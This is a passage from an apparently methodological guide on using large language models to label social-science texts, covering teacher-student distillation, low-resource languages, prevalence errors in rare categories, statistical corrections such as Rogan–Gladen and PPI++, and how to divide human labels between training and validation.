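Each DistilBERT model therefore learned from 800 tweets, more than the political scientist can have labelled. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, measured how well models perform with fewer labelled texts. They repeated 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from published social science and tested every model on 1,000 human-labelled texts per task. The table gives the median scores for BERT and GPT-4.

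| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 1,000 labels from GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

With 250 human labels, BERT missed 70% of the texts it should have found. These medians and the accuracy figures fit a category that covers about 12% of texts, so 250 labels would have included only about 30 positive examples. A more common category would need fewer labels. Two other encoders, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, did about as badly with 250 labels, with F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.37.

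Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested encoders trained on far more data, including 13,000 labelled sentences for sentiment and about 30,000 speeches for parliamentary topics. They compared these encoders with nine language models that they had not fine-tuned, using 14 test sets in English and South Slavic languages. The table shows the average rank of some of these models, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

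| Model | Weights | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Closed | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Closed | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Open | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Closed | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Open | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | Open | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | Open | 7.4 |

Most of the language models matched or beat the encoder on sentiment, even though the encoder was trained on 13,000 examples, but the encoder beat most of them on topics and text genres. "Positive" and "negative" mean much the same in any codebook, whereas a scheme with 22 policy topics has conventions that a short description doesn't fully convey. Human training labels are therefore most useful when the categories are specific to the project.

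The encoder was also much faster. It took 0.02 seconds per parliamentary speech, while most of the language models took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. (The paper gives the language models as three to seven times slower, but its figures work out at 30 to 70 times.) At those speeds, 10,000 texts would take the encoder about three minutes and a language model two to four hours, which is still manageable. For 2.6 million texts, the encoder would need 14 hours and a language model 18 to 42 days.

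### Letting a large model make the training labels

A student classifier combines the encoder's speed with labels that cost very little. The larger model that produces them is called the teacher.

Pangakis and Wolken trained such a student by using 250 human labels per task to check GPT-4 and improve its prompt, then having GPT-4 label 1,000 more texts for BERT to learn from. The median F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.34 when BERT learned directly from 250 human labels. For a project with 250 labels, using them to check a teacher was thus far better than using them to train an encoder. BERT trained on 1,000 human labels did slightly better than the student. It missed more texts that belonged to a category but produced fewer false positives. The result also depended on the encoder. RoBERTa reached only 0.42 with GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.55 with human ones.

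Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, used many more machine labels. They had GPT-4o sort news articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian into the 17 main topics of an industry standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Labelling 29,000 articles took about six hours and cost about €230. The project still needed human labels for its test set, where one annotator labelled all 1,129 articles and a second labelled 339 of them.

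Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 between the two human annotators, 0.69 between GPT-4o and the first, and 0.75 between GPT-4o and the second. GPT-4o therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. The student was XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pre-trained on 100 languages. The table shows how its scores on the human test labels rose with the number of machine labels. Micro F1 equals accuracy here because each article has exactly one topic.

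| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1,000 machine labels | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| Student, 5,000 machine labels | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| Best student, 15,000 machine labels | 0.734 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.722 | 0.731 |

The best student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but it was the best of several training runs. On average, students with 15,000 or more labels came within a point of GPT-4o. Most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 labels, which brought students within about four points.

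The student also had trouble with the same topics as the other annotators. For "economy, business and finance", average alpha across people and GPT-4o was only 0.43, and the student's F1 was around 0.6. The student often labelled articles about gadget sales as science and technology. Its F1 for weather was 0.94 even though weather made up less than 1% of the training labels, so a clear definition mattered more for this student than a large number of examples.

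A single label doesn't show when the teacher is unsure. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the teacher instead lists every label that might fit, and the student works out which one is right. At first, the student's training target divides the probability equally among the candidates. Suppose a question could be about a person or a place. If the student's own predictions, based on similar questions, give "person" 60% and "place" 20%, the next target rescales these to 75% and 25%. The method sets aside texts when the student's most probable label is not on the teacher's list, and later brings some back if the student becomes very confident.

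GPT-3.5 (2022) was the main teacher and RoBERTa was the usual student. The table shows accuracy on the six test sets. The last column gives the accuracy of the same encoder trained on the full set of human labels.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Student, single labels | Student, candidate labels | Encoder, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 77.2 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Purpose of a bank customer's message | 68.9 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
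| Role of a sentence in a medical abstract | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
| News topic | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 95.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Medical condition | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Candidate labels beat single ones on every task. For question types, GPT-3.5's candidate lists averaged 1.7 labels and contained the correct one 89% of the time, while its single answers on the same training texts were right 71% of the time. But on the first three tasks, human labels were still 10 to 17 points ahead, because a better training method could not make up for GPT-3.5 applying the categories differently from the people who had designed them.

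All three studies used closed models as teachers, though the method doesn't require this. An open-weight teacher has the advantage that the researcher can read its label probabilities and train the student on those, instead of asking the teacher for a list of candidate labels. A current open model would probably be a better teacher than GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4, but none of these studies tested one as a teacher.

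### Which errors the student repeats

Random errors in the teacher's labels partly average out. Suppose the teacher has the error rates from the worked table, so it labels 70% of members and 4.7% of non-members (45 of 950) "yes". Suppose also that these errors are random, so every member has the same 30% chance of being missed, whatever its wording.

A student encoder tends to learn common patterns before it memorises single texts. If training stops in time, it gives the same label to texts that look alike to it, such as tweets asking people to vote for a candidate. That label is the group's most common one, so random errors average out as the group grows. The label is wrong 30% of the time for a single tweet, 22% for a group of three and only 3% for a group of 21.

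A perfect student with unlimited training data would learn the exact probability that the teacher labels each kind of text "yes". If all texts were clear-cut, it would learn 0.70 for members and 0.047 for non-members. A cut-off of 0.5 separates the two, so the student would make none of the teacher's 60 errors.

Borderline texts are different. If p is the true probability that a text belongs to the category, the student learns

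0.70 × p + 0.047 × (1 − p)

For a kind of text that belongs 60% of the time, this comes to 0.44, so the student answers "no". The result passes 0.5 only when p is above about 0.69. The student is therefore too strict, even with purely random errors and unlimited data, because the teacher misses members much more often than it wrongly flags other texts.

The researcher can correct this by lowering the cut-off to the value the student learns when p is 0.5, which is (0.70 + 0.047) / 2, or about 0.37. This requires estimating the two error rates from human labels, and recall is hard to estimate precisely when the category is rare. With a validation sample of 500 texts, the interval for recall ran from 0.50 to 0.84, so the right cut-off could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.44. If the teacher's recall fell below 0.5, a perfect student with the usual cut-off would never label a text "yes".

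Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of categories. Under simplified conditions, a student that learns from the teacher's top two labels can become completely accurate if the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. A student that learns from single labels needs the correct label to lead by a wider margin. In the proof, they treat the teacher as an ordinary classifier and assume that errors depend only on a text's true category.

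Systematic errors break that assumption because they don't average out. If the teacher flags every tweet about a mayor, more data only reinforces that rule in the student. Pangakis and Wolken warn that training on GPT-4's labels would magnify such errors instead of offsetting them.

The paper's figures suggest that many of GPT-4's errors were systematic. About half of the texts GPT-4 flagged were false alarms, and so were about half of those its student flagged. If GPT-4's false alarms had been random, the student should have dropped many of them and had higher precision. The comparison isn't conclusive, since these are medians over different tasks and 1,000 labels may be too few for random errors to average out.

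*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on abusive language that includes examples of both outcomes. Horych and colleagues (2025) had three language models vote on 48,330 labels for media bias, and students trained on these labels beat the individual teachers by 5% to 9% on the Matthews correlation. With three teachers and so many labels, random errors had plenty of opportunity to cancel out. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Flan-T5 consistently labelled too few texts as abusive, and Llama 2 Chat too many, across several datasets and prompts. Such errors would not cancel out, and a student of either model would probably inherit its bias.

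A researcher can look for systematic errors by reading the validation texts that the teacher mislabelled and checking whether they have something in common. If most of the false positives mention a mayor, for example, the codebook in the prompt needs another rule before the teacher labels any training data.

### Languages with little labelled text

In many languages, labelled texts are scarce and the language model has also seen little text of any kind. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks whose English and South Slavic test sets followed the same procedure. Macro F1 was 2 to 7 points lower in the South Slavic languages than in English for sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower for parliamentary topics. For both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, the gap was 5 points on sentiment and 7 on topics, although none of the eight languages Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.3 is South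 Slavic.

The results for Marathi, an Indian language, are worse. *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models with BERT-type encoders trained on labelled Marathi data. The open models in the table are Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 (all 2024), and each score is the better of two results, one with examples in the prompt and one without.

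| Marathi task | Best open model | GPT-4o | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 3 labels | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, 2 labels | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Hate speech, 4 labels | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| News headlines, 12 labels | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| News paragraphs, 12 labels | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Full news articles, 12 labels | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The encoders did better on every task except sentiment, where GPT-4o was slightly ahead. Difficulty with Marathi probably doesn't fully explain this, because the language models understood it well enough to judge sentiment. They did worst on the four-way hate speech task, which separates hateful, offensive and profane posts, distinctions the encoders had learned from labels in the same datasets. These models are at least two years old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but current models will probably still have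 trouble with distinctions that nobody has explained to them.

Overlapping categories cause similar problems in Bangla. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, asked 17 open and closed models from 2023 to 2025 to label 5,000 social media comments as harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. Many F1 scores were below 0.45. Larger models were not reliably better, and the open Qwen 2.5 7B gave more consistent labels than GPT-3.5. The prompts also gave the model an identity. Changing it from journalist to non-journalist altered 31% of GPT-3.5's labels, while switching between female and not female altered fewer than 1% of Qwen 2.5's.

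The six labels were hard to tell apart in any language, since a violent comment is usually also harmful and offensive. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues reduced the number of labels, and removing "offensive" helped most. Inconsistent scores also make the study hard to interpret. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has an F1 of about 0.44 in the main test but above 0.75 in the test of different prompts, which used some of the same material. The study shows that using these models for Bangla hate speech without a validation sample would be risky, but it provides little evidence of how much of the difficulty comes from the language.

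Labels from another language can help. Kuzman and Ljubešić trained student models on 5,000 articles in one language and tested them on the others, and macro F1 stayed between 0.66 and 0.74. The student trained on Croatian articles scored 0.74 on Greek ones, higher than the 0.71 scored by the student trained on Greek. A project in a smaller language may therefore be able to train on labels from a better-resourced language and keep its own few labels for testing. The study classified news topics, which are much the same across Europe, and the approach may work less well for hate speech, which often depends on local slang and politics.

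### Dividing the labels between training and testing

How best to divide the labels depends mainly on how many there are. The table gives a reasonable plan for each number of labels. The fourth column shows roughly how large a difference in accuracy between two methods must be to be unlikely to be due to chance. It assumes that on 10% of the texts one method is right and the other wrong.

| Human labels | For training | For testing | Detectable difference | Methods to compare |
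|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 points | Zero-shot models |
| 250 | 0 | 250 | 4 points | Zero-shot models, a student classifier |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 4 points | The same, plus a fine-tuned open model |
| 1,000 | 800, in rotation | 1,000, in rotation | 2 points | The same, plus an encoder trained on human labels |

Without human labels, a researcher can run a model but can't tell how often the model is wrong. The first 100 labels should therefore all go into testing. A researcher who also wants to revise the prompt could split 250 labels into 100 for trying out versions and 150 for the final test.

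At 500 labels, fine-tuning becomes worth trying, with half the labels used for training and half for testing, as Alizadeh and colleagues also recommend. Researchers should test the zero-shot model on the same half, since a current model may already do so well that 250 training labels add little. Fine-tuning is most likely to help when the zero-shot model's errors follow a pattern that the researcher can recognise but can't state as a rule.

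An encoder trained only on human labels becomes competitive at around 1,000 labels, with cross-validation so that each label is used for both training and testing. With fewer labels, a student classifier trained on the large model's labels is usually the better way to get a fast model. Neither is necessary for 10,000 tweets, because the large model can label them all in an afternoon.

These plans assume a fairly common category. If only 5% of texts belong to the category, 250 randomly chosen training labels will include only about 12 positive examples, and a model fine-tuned on them may learn to answer "no" every time.

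## What goes wrong with rare categories

In the worked table, the model correctly leaves out 95% of the texts that don't belong to the category, yet more than half of the texts it flags are wrong. Non-members outnumber members by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The formula for precision shows how this depends on prevalence:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

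The numerator is the share of all texts that the model flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. For the worked table, this gives 0.035/0.080, or 0.44, as before. The next table holds recall and specificity fixed and varies the prevalence.

| True prevalence | Precision | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 11% |
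| 5% | 0.44 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.13 | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 4.8% |

The last column matters most for estimating how common a category is. If 1% of one outlet's tweets belong to the category and 0.1% of another's do, the true difference is tenfold, but the model flags 5.4% of the first outlet's tweets and 4.8% of the second's. Almost all of those flags are false alarms. When the category is common, the model flags too few texts, because the 30% of category members it misses outnumber the false alarms. With these error rates, misses and false alarms cancel out at a prevalence of about 14%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same pattern in content moderation, where measured prevalence is too high when true prevalence is below a certain level and too low when it is above it.

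For a rare category, specificity matters much more than recall. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.13 to 0.18. Specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.3% for half of the flags to be right.

False alarms also distort any test that uses the machine labels as the reference. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for radiology reports in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. At 10% prevalence, with labels that had perfect recall but 90% specificity, a flawless diagnostic model appeared to find only 53% of cases, because the other 47% were labelling errors. The same would happen to a student classifier tested on its teacher's labels.

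### Why the model's total can be far off

An encoder classifier trained on human labels for a random sample of texts learns roughly how common the category is, because predicting "yes" too often increases its training error. A prompted language model usually gets a definition and one text at a time. It has no information about the category's true prevalence or how many earlier texts it flagged, so nothing corrects it if it flags too many or too few. The number it flags depends on how it interprets the definition and on any bias towards one label from its training.

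*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how much this leaning can vary. The study tested three open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr (2023), Mistral Instruct v0.3 (2024) and Qwen 2.5 (2024), on 500 tweets, of which 43% were hate speech. Because the category wasn't rare, the last column gives the share of tweets each model would flag if only 5% were hateful and its error rates stayed the same.

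| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged | Share flagged (true share 43.0%) | Share flagged if 5% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 55% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 62% |

Zephyr's total was exactly right because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted it. Whether the errors cancel depends on how common hateful tweets are. If they made up 5% of the collection, the same error rates would give an estimate five times too high. The actual overestimate would probably be smaller, because most tweets in an ordinary collection don't resemble hate speech and are easier to exclude correctly.

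Whether a model overuses or underuses a label can depend on the category. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others, so it used the "offensive" label far too rarely. Kotte suggests that the later stages of training, which teach models to avoid harmful output, make some models underuse unpleasant labels and others overuse them. The three models differ in many other ways, so the study can't confirm this explanation.

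Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Kotte tried adding a reminder about safety and fairness, describing the model as a deterministic labelling function, and asking for brief reasoning. Mistral's estimate for hate speech never fell below 65%.

Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, tested a category that really was rare. They collected texts about homelessness from social media, news and council meetings, and three trained people labelled 1,698 of them. Only 42 texts, or 2.5%, expressed opposition to shelters or housing nearby. With no examples in the prompt, all six models overestimated this share:

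| Model | Weights | Excess over the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Closed | 4.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Closed | 5.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | Open | 15.7 points |
| Phi-4 Mini (2025) | Open | 16.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | Open | 37.5 points |

Qwen applied the label to about 40% of the texts. Even if it found all 42 texts that belonged in the category, only about 6% of its labels could have been right. GPT-4.1's precision can't have been much above a third, even though the number of extra texts it labelled looks small.

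By contrast, the models underestimated a very common label. About 83% of the texts stated a fact or claim, and the models' estimates were 34 percentage points too low on average. This fits the arithmetic above, since misses outweigh false alarms when most texts have the label.

In many of the false alarms, the models seem to have treated talk of housing as opposition to it. Karr and colleagues looked at 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly labelled as opposition. About 90% contained words about housing or homelessness, compared with 72% of the texts that every model had correctly excluded from that category, and 32% contained a question mark, compared with 10%. Only 8.5% contained verbs of opposition. A study that used these labels to compare cities could end up measuring how much each city discusses housing.

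### When the instructions name a default label

Codebooks often include a rule for when annotators are unsure. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, blame such a rule for models missing most of the texts in rare categories in a collection of 58,000 Bengali social media comments. They told ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, all closed models, to choose "Other" for unclear topics, "Neutral" for unclear sentiment, and "No" for unclear cases of hate or sarcasm. They also told the models to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate.

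All four models labelled the same fifth of the collection. They agreed on nearly all of the comments because they nearly always gave the label "No", and they hardly ever agreed on a "Yes". For sarcasm, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, was −0.001, which is no better than chance.

Pramanik and colleagues then compared the models with human labels for 500 comments.

| Comments labelled "Yes" | People | Claude | Gemini | Grok | ChatGPT |
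|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The totals in the paper's table show that the models missed, on average, at least 70% of hateful comments and 61% of sarcastic ones. For example, 46 comments were hateful and the models flagged an average of only 14, so they can't have found more than that. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 79% and 75%, but they seem to come from comparing totals instead of checking which comments the models found, and they don't quite match the totals in the table.

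The human reference labels also have limitations. The paper describes the 500 comments as a "stratified random" sample without explaining the strata, and it doesn't report how many people labelled them or how well those people agreed. The annotators used the same guidelines as the models, including the default rule.

The rule is a less convincing explanation because people followed it too and still labelled 46 comments as hateful. Claude also followed it, yet used "Neutral" far less often than people did (173 comments against 316). The study did not include a run without the rule, so it is unknown how much of the problem the rule caused. The models also received whole files of comments at once, which may have lowered accuracy, as it did for some models in Pipal and colleagues' tests.

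Models can overuse a neutral label even when the prompt doesn't tell them to favour it. In Kotte's study, 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion opposed it, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two models 43.9%. All three used "none" too often, although the prompt only listed it as one of three options.

Default labels also affect student classifiers. Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 models on the machine labels, and several of the best did little more than repeat the default. When tested against the human labels for sarcasm, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 0.93 and a macro F1 of 0.48, the same scores as a program that always outputs "No".

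### Whether a trained classifier does better

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a language model or a trained classifier handles rare categories better. The number of training examples explains much of the difference.

In *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports* (2024), Okasa, de León and colleagues classified sentences from reviews of Swiss grant proposals. They gave Llama 3 8B (2024) a one-sentence definition of each category, with one example that belonged and one that didn't, then tested it on 500 sentences. The table shows its results for four of the less common categories.

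| Category | Prevalence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the methods | 8.5% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Feasibility of the project | 6.3% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 4.5% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Numbers describing the applicant, such as publication counts | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The same model with the same kind of prompt missed nearly 90% of the sentences about suitability. It found about seven of the eight sentences that gave numbers about the applicant, but wrongly flagged about 64 others.

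Encoder classifiers trained on 2,500 labelled sentences did better than Llama in every category. For numbers about the applicant, the encoder's macro F1 was 0.93 and Llama's was 0.55, though the test set had only eight such sentences, too few to measure the gap precisely. Okasa and colleagues got these results by training a separate encoder for each category. A single encoder trained on all twelve categories found none of the eight sentences.

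In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when sorting 1,828 comments on code into 17 types. Llama 3.1 405B (2024) had a higher F1 than a trained classifier for most of the infrequent types. For naming comments (76 in the data), its F1 was 0.58 and the classifier's was 0.28. The classifier found none of the 12 comments about functional defects, while Llama found about a quarter.

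However, Llama's precision on those defects was only 7%, so about 14 out of 15 flags were wrong. Llama also found none of the 30 comments about interfaces or the 34 about resources. The smaller Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B (both 2024), which are easier to run locally, scored below the classifier overall.

The grant study's encoder had about 40 training examples of its rarest category and only one category to learn. The code-review classifier had about 11 examples of functional defects and had to learn 17 types at once, a set-up that also failed in the grant study. A trained classifier can therefore be the better choice once a project has a few dozen examples of a category and a separate model for it. With only about ten examples, a language model will probably find more of the category's members than a trained classifier would, but most of the items it flags may still not belong.

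### Changing how the model labels

The easiest change is to remove any rule that names a default label and add "unclear" as a separate answer. Pramanik and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. A researcher can then count the unclear texts and read some of them, which isn't possible when a default rule labels them "No". However, the model may start flagging borderline texts it used to leave out. At 5% prevalence, each one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9.5 wrong flags per 1,000 texts, while a 10-point rise in recall adds only 5 correct ones.

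With an open-weight model, the researcher can also require a higher probability of "yes" before the program flags a text. The right cut-off can be very high. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct for a collection in which half of the texts belong to the category, but only 5% of the researcher's texts do. The odds that any text belongs are then 19 times lower than the model's output implies. A text with a probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. A text is more likely than not to belong only if the model gives it a probability above 95%.

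Nobody knows what prevalence a language model's probabilities correspond to, so the researcher has to choose the cut-off using labelled texts. Karr and colleagues used a similar cut-off for votes, flagging a text as opposition to nearby housing only if enough of the six models labelled it that way.

| Votes needed | Difference from the true share |
|---|---|
| Any one model | +21.0 points |
| Half of the models | +5.7 points |
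| Two thirds of the models | +1.9 points |
| All six models | −2.6 points |

Requiring all six votes removed almost every flag, including nearly all the correct ones. The two-thirds rule brought the total close to the truth, but flags can add up to the right total even when some are wrong, as Zephyr's did. A cut-off also can't remove errors the model is sure about. If the model gives 99% to every text that mentions affordable housing, no cut-off will separate those texts from real opposition.

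Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects. When Karr and colleagues added five, the models' combined excess for opposition to housing roughly halved, from 5.7 to 2.8 points, but the excess for harmful generalisations about homeless people rose from 4.3 to 6.8 points. Balancing the examples doesn't guarantee a sensible total either. Okasa and colleagues' prompt had one example of each kind, and Llama still flagged 13% of the sentences that gave no numbers about the applicant.

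Balanced examples have a clearer purpose in training, where a model may otherwise see too few texts from the rare category to learn from. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (Nowak, Figge and Häussler, 2025) reports that including rare classes more often in the fine-tuning data can help a language model identify them. But a model trained on data that is half "yes" also learns to expect half of all texts to belong to the category, so it will flag too many in the real collection unless the researcher raises the cut-off as described above.

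### Correcting the count

A researcher who only needs the prevalence can leave the labels alone and correct the total. The share the model flags is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

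For the worked table, this gives (0.08 + 0.953 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.953 − 1) = 0.033/0.653 = 0.05, the true value. The correction does not identify which 45 of the 80 flagged texts were flagged wrongly, so it can't fix a comparison or a regression that uses the individual labels.

The correction works perfectly here only because the error rates come from the same 1,000 texts. If the true specificity were 0.97, the corrected figure would be 7.5%, and if it were 0.93, the figure would be 1.6%. At 0.92 or below, the correction gives zero or a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the model is hardly better than guessing.

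Suppose the political scientist has human labels for 200 tweets drawn at random from a collection of 10,000, and the model flagged 8% of the whole collection. If the sample has the same proportions as the worked table, all three methods below estimate a prevalence of 5%, but with different margins of error.

| Method | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the human labels and ignore the model | ±3.0 points |
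| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 200 texts | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++, which combines both sets of labels | ±2.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the model, mainly because small errors in the estimated specificity have such a large effect. PPI++ is a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human count and adjusts it according to how typical the sample is:

prevalence = human share in sample + λ × (flagged share in collection − flagged share in sample)

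Suppose people put 5% of the sample in the category, and the model flagged 10% of the sample but only 8% of the collection. The category is probably overrepresented in the sample, so the estimate should be lower than 5%. The best λ for the worked table is about 0.42, which gives 5% + 0.42 × (8% − 10%) = 4.2%. The gain in precision depends on the Matthews correlation between the two sets of labels. It is modest at a correlation of 0.52, where 200 labels give about as precise an estimate as 275 would without the model. The method can hardly make the estimate worse if the researcher chooses λ well.

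Evidence on how these methods behave for rare categories is limited. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares six estimators in simulations, but only for prevalences between 10% and 90%.

Rogan–Gladen is more useful than PPI++ when a large earlier validation has measured the error rates, because PPI++ needs new human labels from the material it measures. Recall and specificity may still apply to next year's tweets if the texts are similar, but precision doesn't, because it changes with prevalence.

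*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from UK police. The models flagged vulnerability too often. Correcting for this lowered the estimate for every type, but the intervals stayed wide, particularly for the less common types, partly because people had reviewed only a small sample.

No correction can help if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations with automated agents for defects, found only about a fifth of the known kinds, and flagged nothing in one batch. A count of zero from such a model is weak evidence of how many defects there were.

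*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, where the prevalence is close to one in a thousand. At that prevalence, even a specificity slightly below perfect produces more false positives than true cases, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first filter, 78% of which were true cases. This made the correction stable, but it can't account for cases the filter missed.

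### Measuring recall with few members

All of these remedies need an estimate of the model's errors, and recall is especially hard to measure for a rare category. At 5% prevalence, 200 random texts contain about 10 that belong to the category. If the model finds 7 of them, its estimated recall is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.89. About one in 16 such samples will contain five or fewer texts from the category. Karr and colleagues suggest auditing about 200 texts for a category of this size. An audit that small can check the prevalence to within a few points, but it can't distinguish a model that finds half of the category's texts from one that finds most of them.

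The alternative is to label more of the texts the model flagged, since they include most of the category's members. In a collection of 10,000 texts with the worked table's error rates, the model flags 800 and leaves 9,200 unflagged. The table compares two ways to allocate 200 labels.

| | 200 random texts | 100 flagged and 100 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged texts labelled | 16 | 100 |
| True members among them | 7 | 44 |
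| Interval for precision | 0.23 to 0.67 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Unflagged texts labelled | 184 | 100 |
| Missed members expected among them | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Standard error of recall | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The split sample measures precision much better but recall slightly worse, because all the missed members are among the unflagged texts. Each unflagged text in the sample stands for 92 others. If the researcher finds one missed member among the 100 sampled, estimated recall is 0.79, and if the researcher finds three, it is 0.56. About one sample in five will contain no missed members, and recall will appear to be perfect.

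A split sample also needs weights. Suppose the researcher finds 44 members among the flagged texts and 2 among the unflagged ones. Dividing 44 by 46 overstates recall, at 96%, because each flagged text represents 8 in the collection and each unflagged text represents 92. The weighted estimate is (44 × 8) / (44 × 8 + 2 × 92), or 66%. *Counting the Uncounted* weights its counts this way, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends the same for any validation sample that deliberately includes more high-risk texts.

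An open-weight model's probabilities can make the search for missed members more efficient. The researcher can rank the unflagged texts by their probability of "yes" and label a larger share of those near the top. If 120 of the 150 missed members were among the 1,000 highest-ranked unflagged texts, the researcher could divide the 200 labels among 50 flagged texts, 50 of those 1,000 and 100 of the remaining unflagged texts. The standard error of recall would fall to about 0.10. A random sample would need roughly twice as many labels to match that. The gain disappears if the model gives the members it misses the same low probabilities as the other unflagged texts.

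Information from outside the model can also help find members of rare categories. Okasa and colleagues drew 1,000 of their sentences equally from the five sections of the review form, because some rare categories were more common in certain sections. A keyword search can find members too, but it tends to find the obvious ones, so a model's recall measured on them will look too high.

At 1% prevalence, even a careful design may not be enough to measure recall. If 100 of 10,000 tweets are threats against election officials, a model with the worked table's error rates would flag 539 tweets, of which 70 would be real threats. A researcher who read 500 of the flagged tweets would find about 65 threats, compared with about five in 500 random tweets. The researcher could report that at least 0.65% of the tweets were threats, and would have 65 confirmed examples to study or train on. But they still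 wouldn't know how many threats the model had missed.

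## What happens when people also disagree

Accuracy, recall and precision count every mismatch with the human reference label as the model's error. This is misleading if two careful people would also have disagreed about how to label the text, and the remedy depends on why they would disagree.

### Three sources of disagreement

The simplest kind of disagreement comes from a careless annotator. Suppose a tweet reads "Senate passes the highway bill, 68 votes to 30." Under Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' codebook, a tweet that refers to a law is political. Someone who marks this tweet non-political has probably misclicked or stopped reading, and would correct the label on a second look.

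Careful annotators disagree when a codebook is underspecified. For example, a British MP praises a colleague's "distinguished record" of fighting for local health services. The codebook defines emotive rhetoric as emotionally charged language but doesn't mention parliamentary courtesies, so two annotators can understand the remark in the same way and still label it differently. A rule about courtesies would settle how to label this remark and similar ones.

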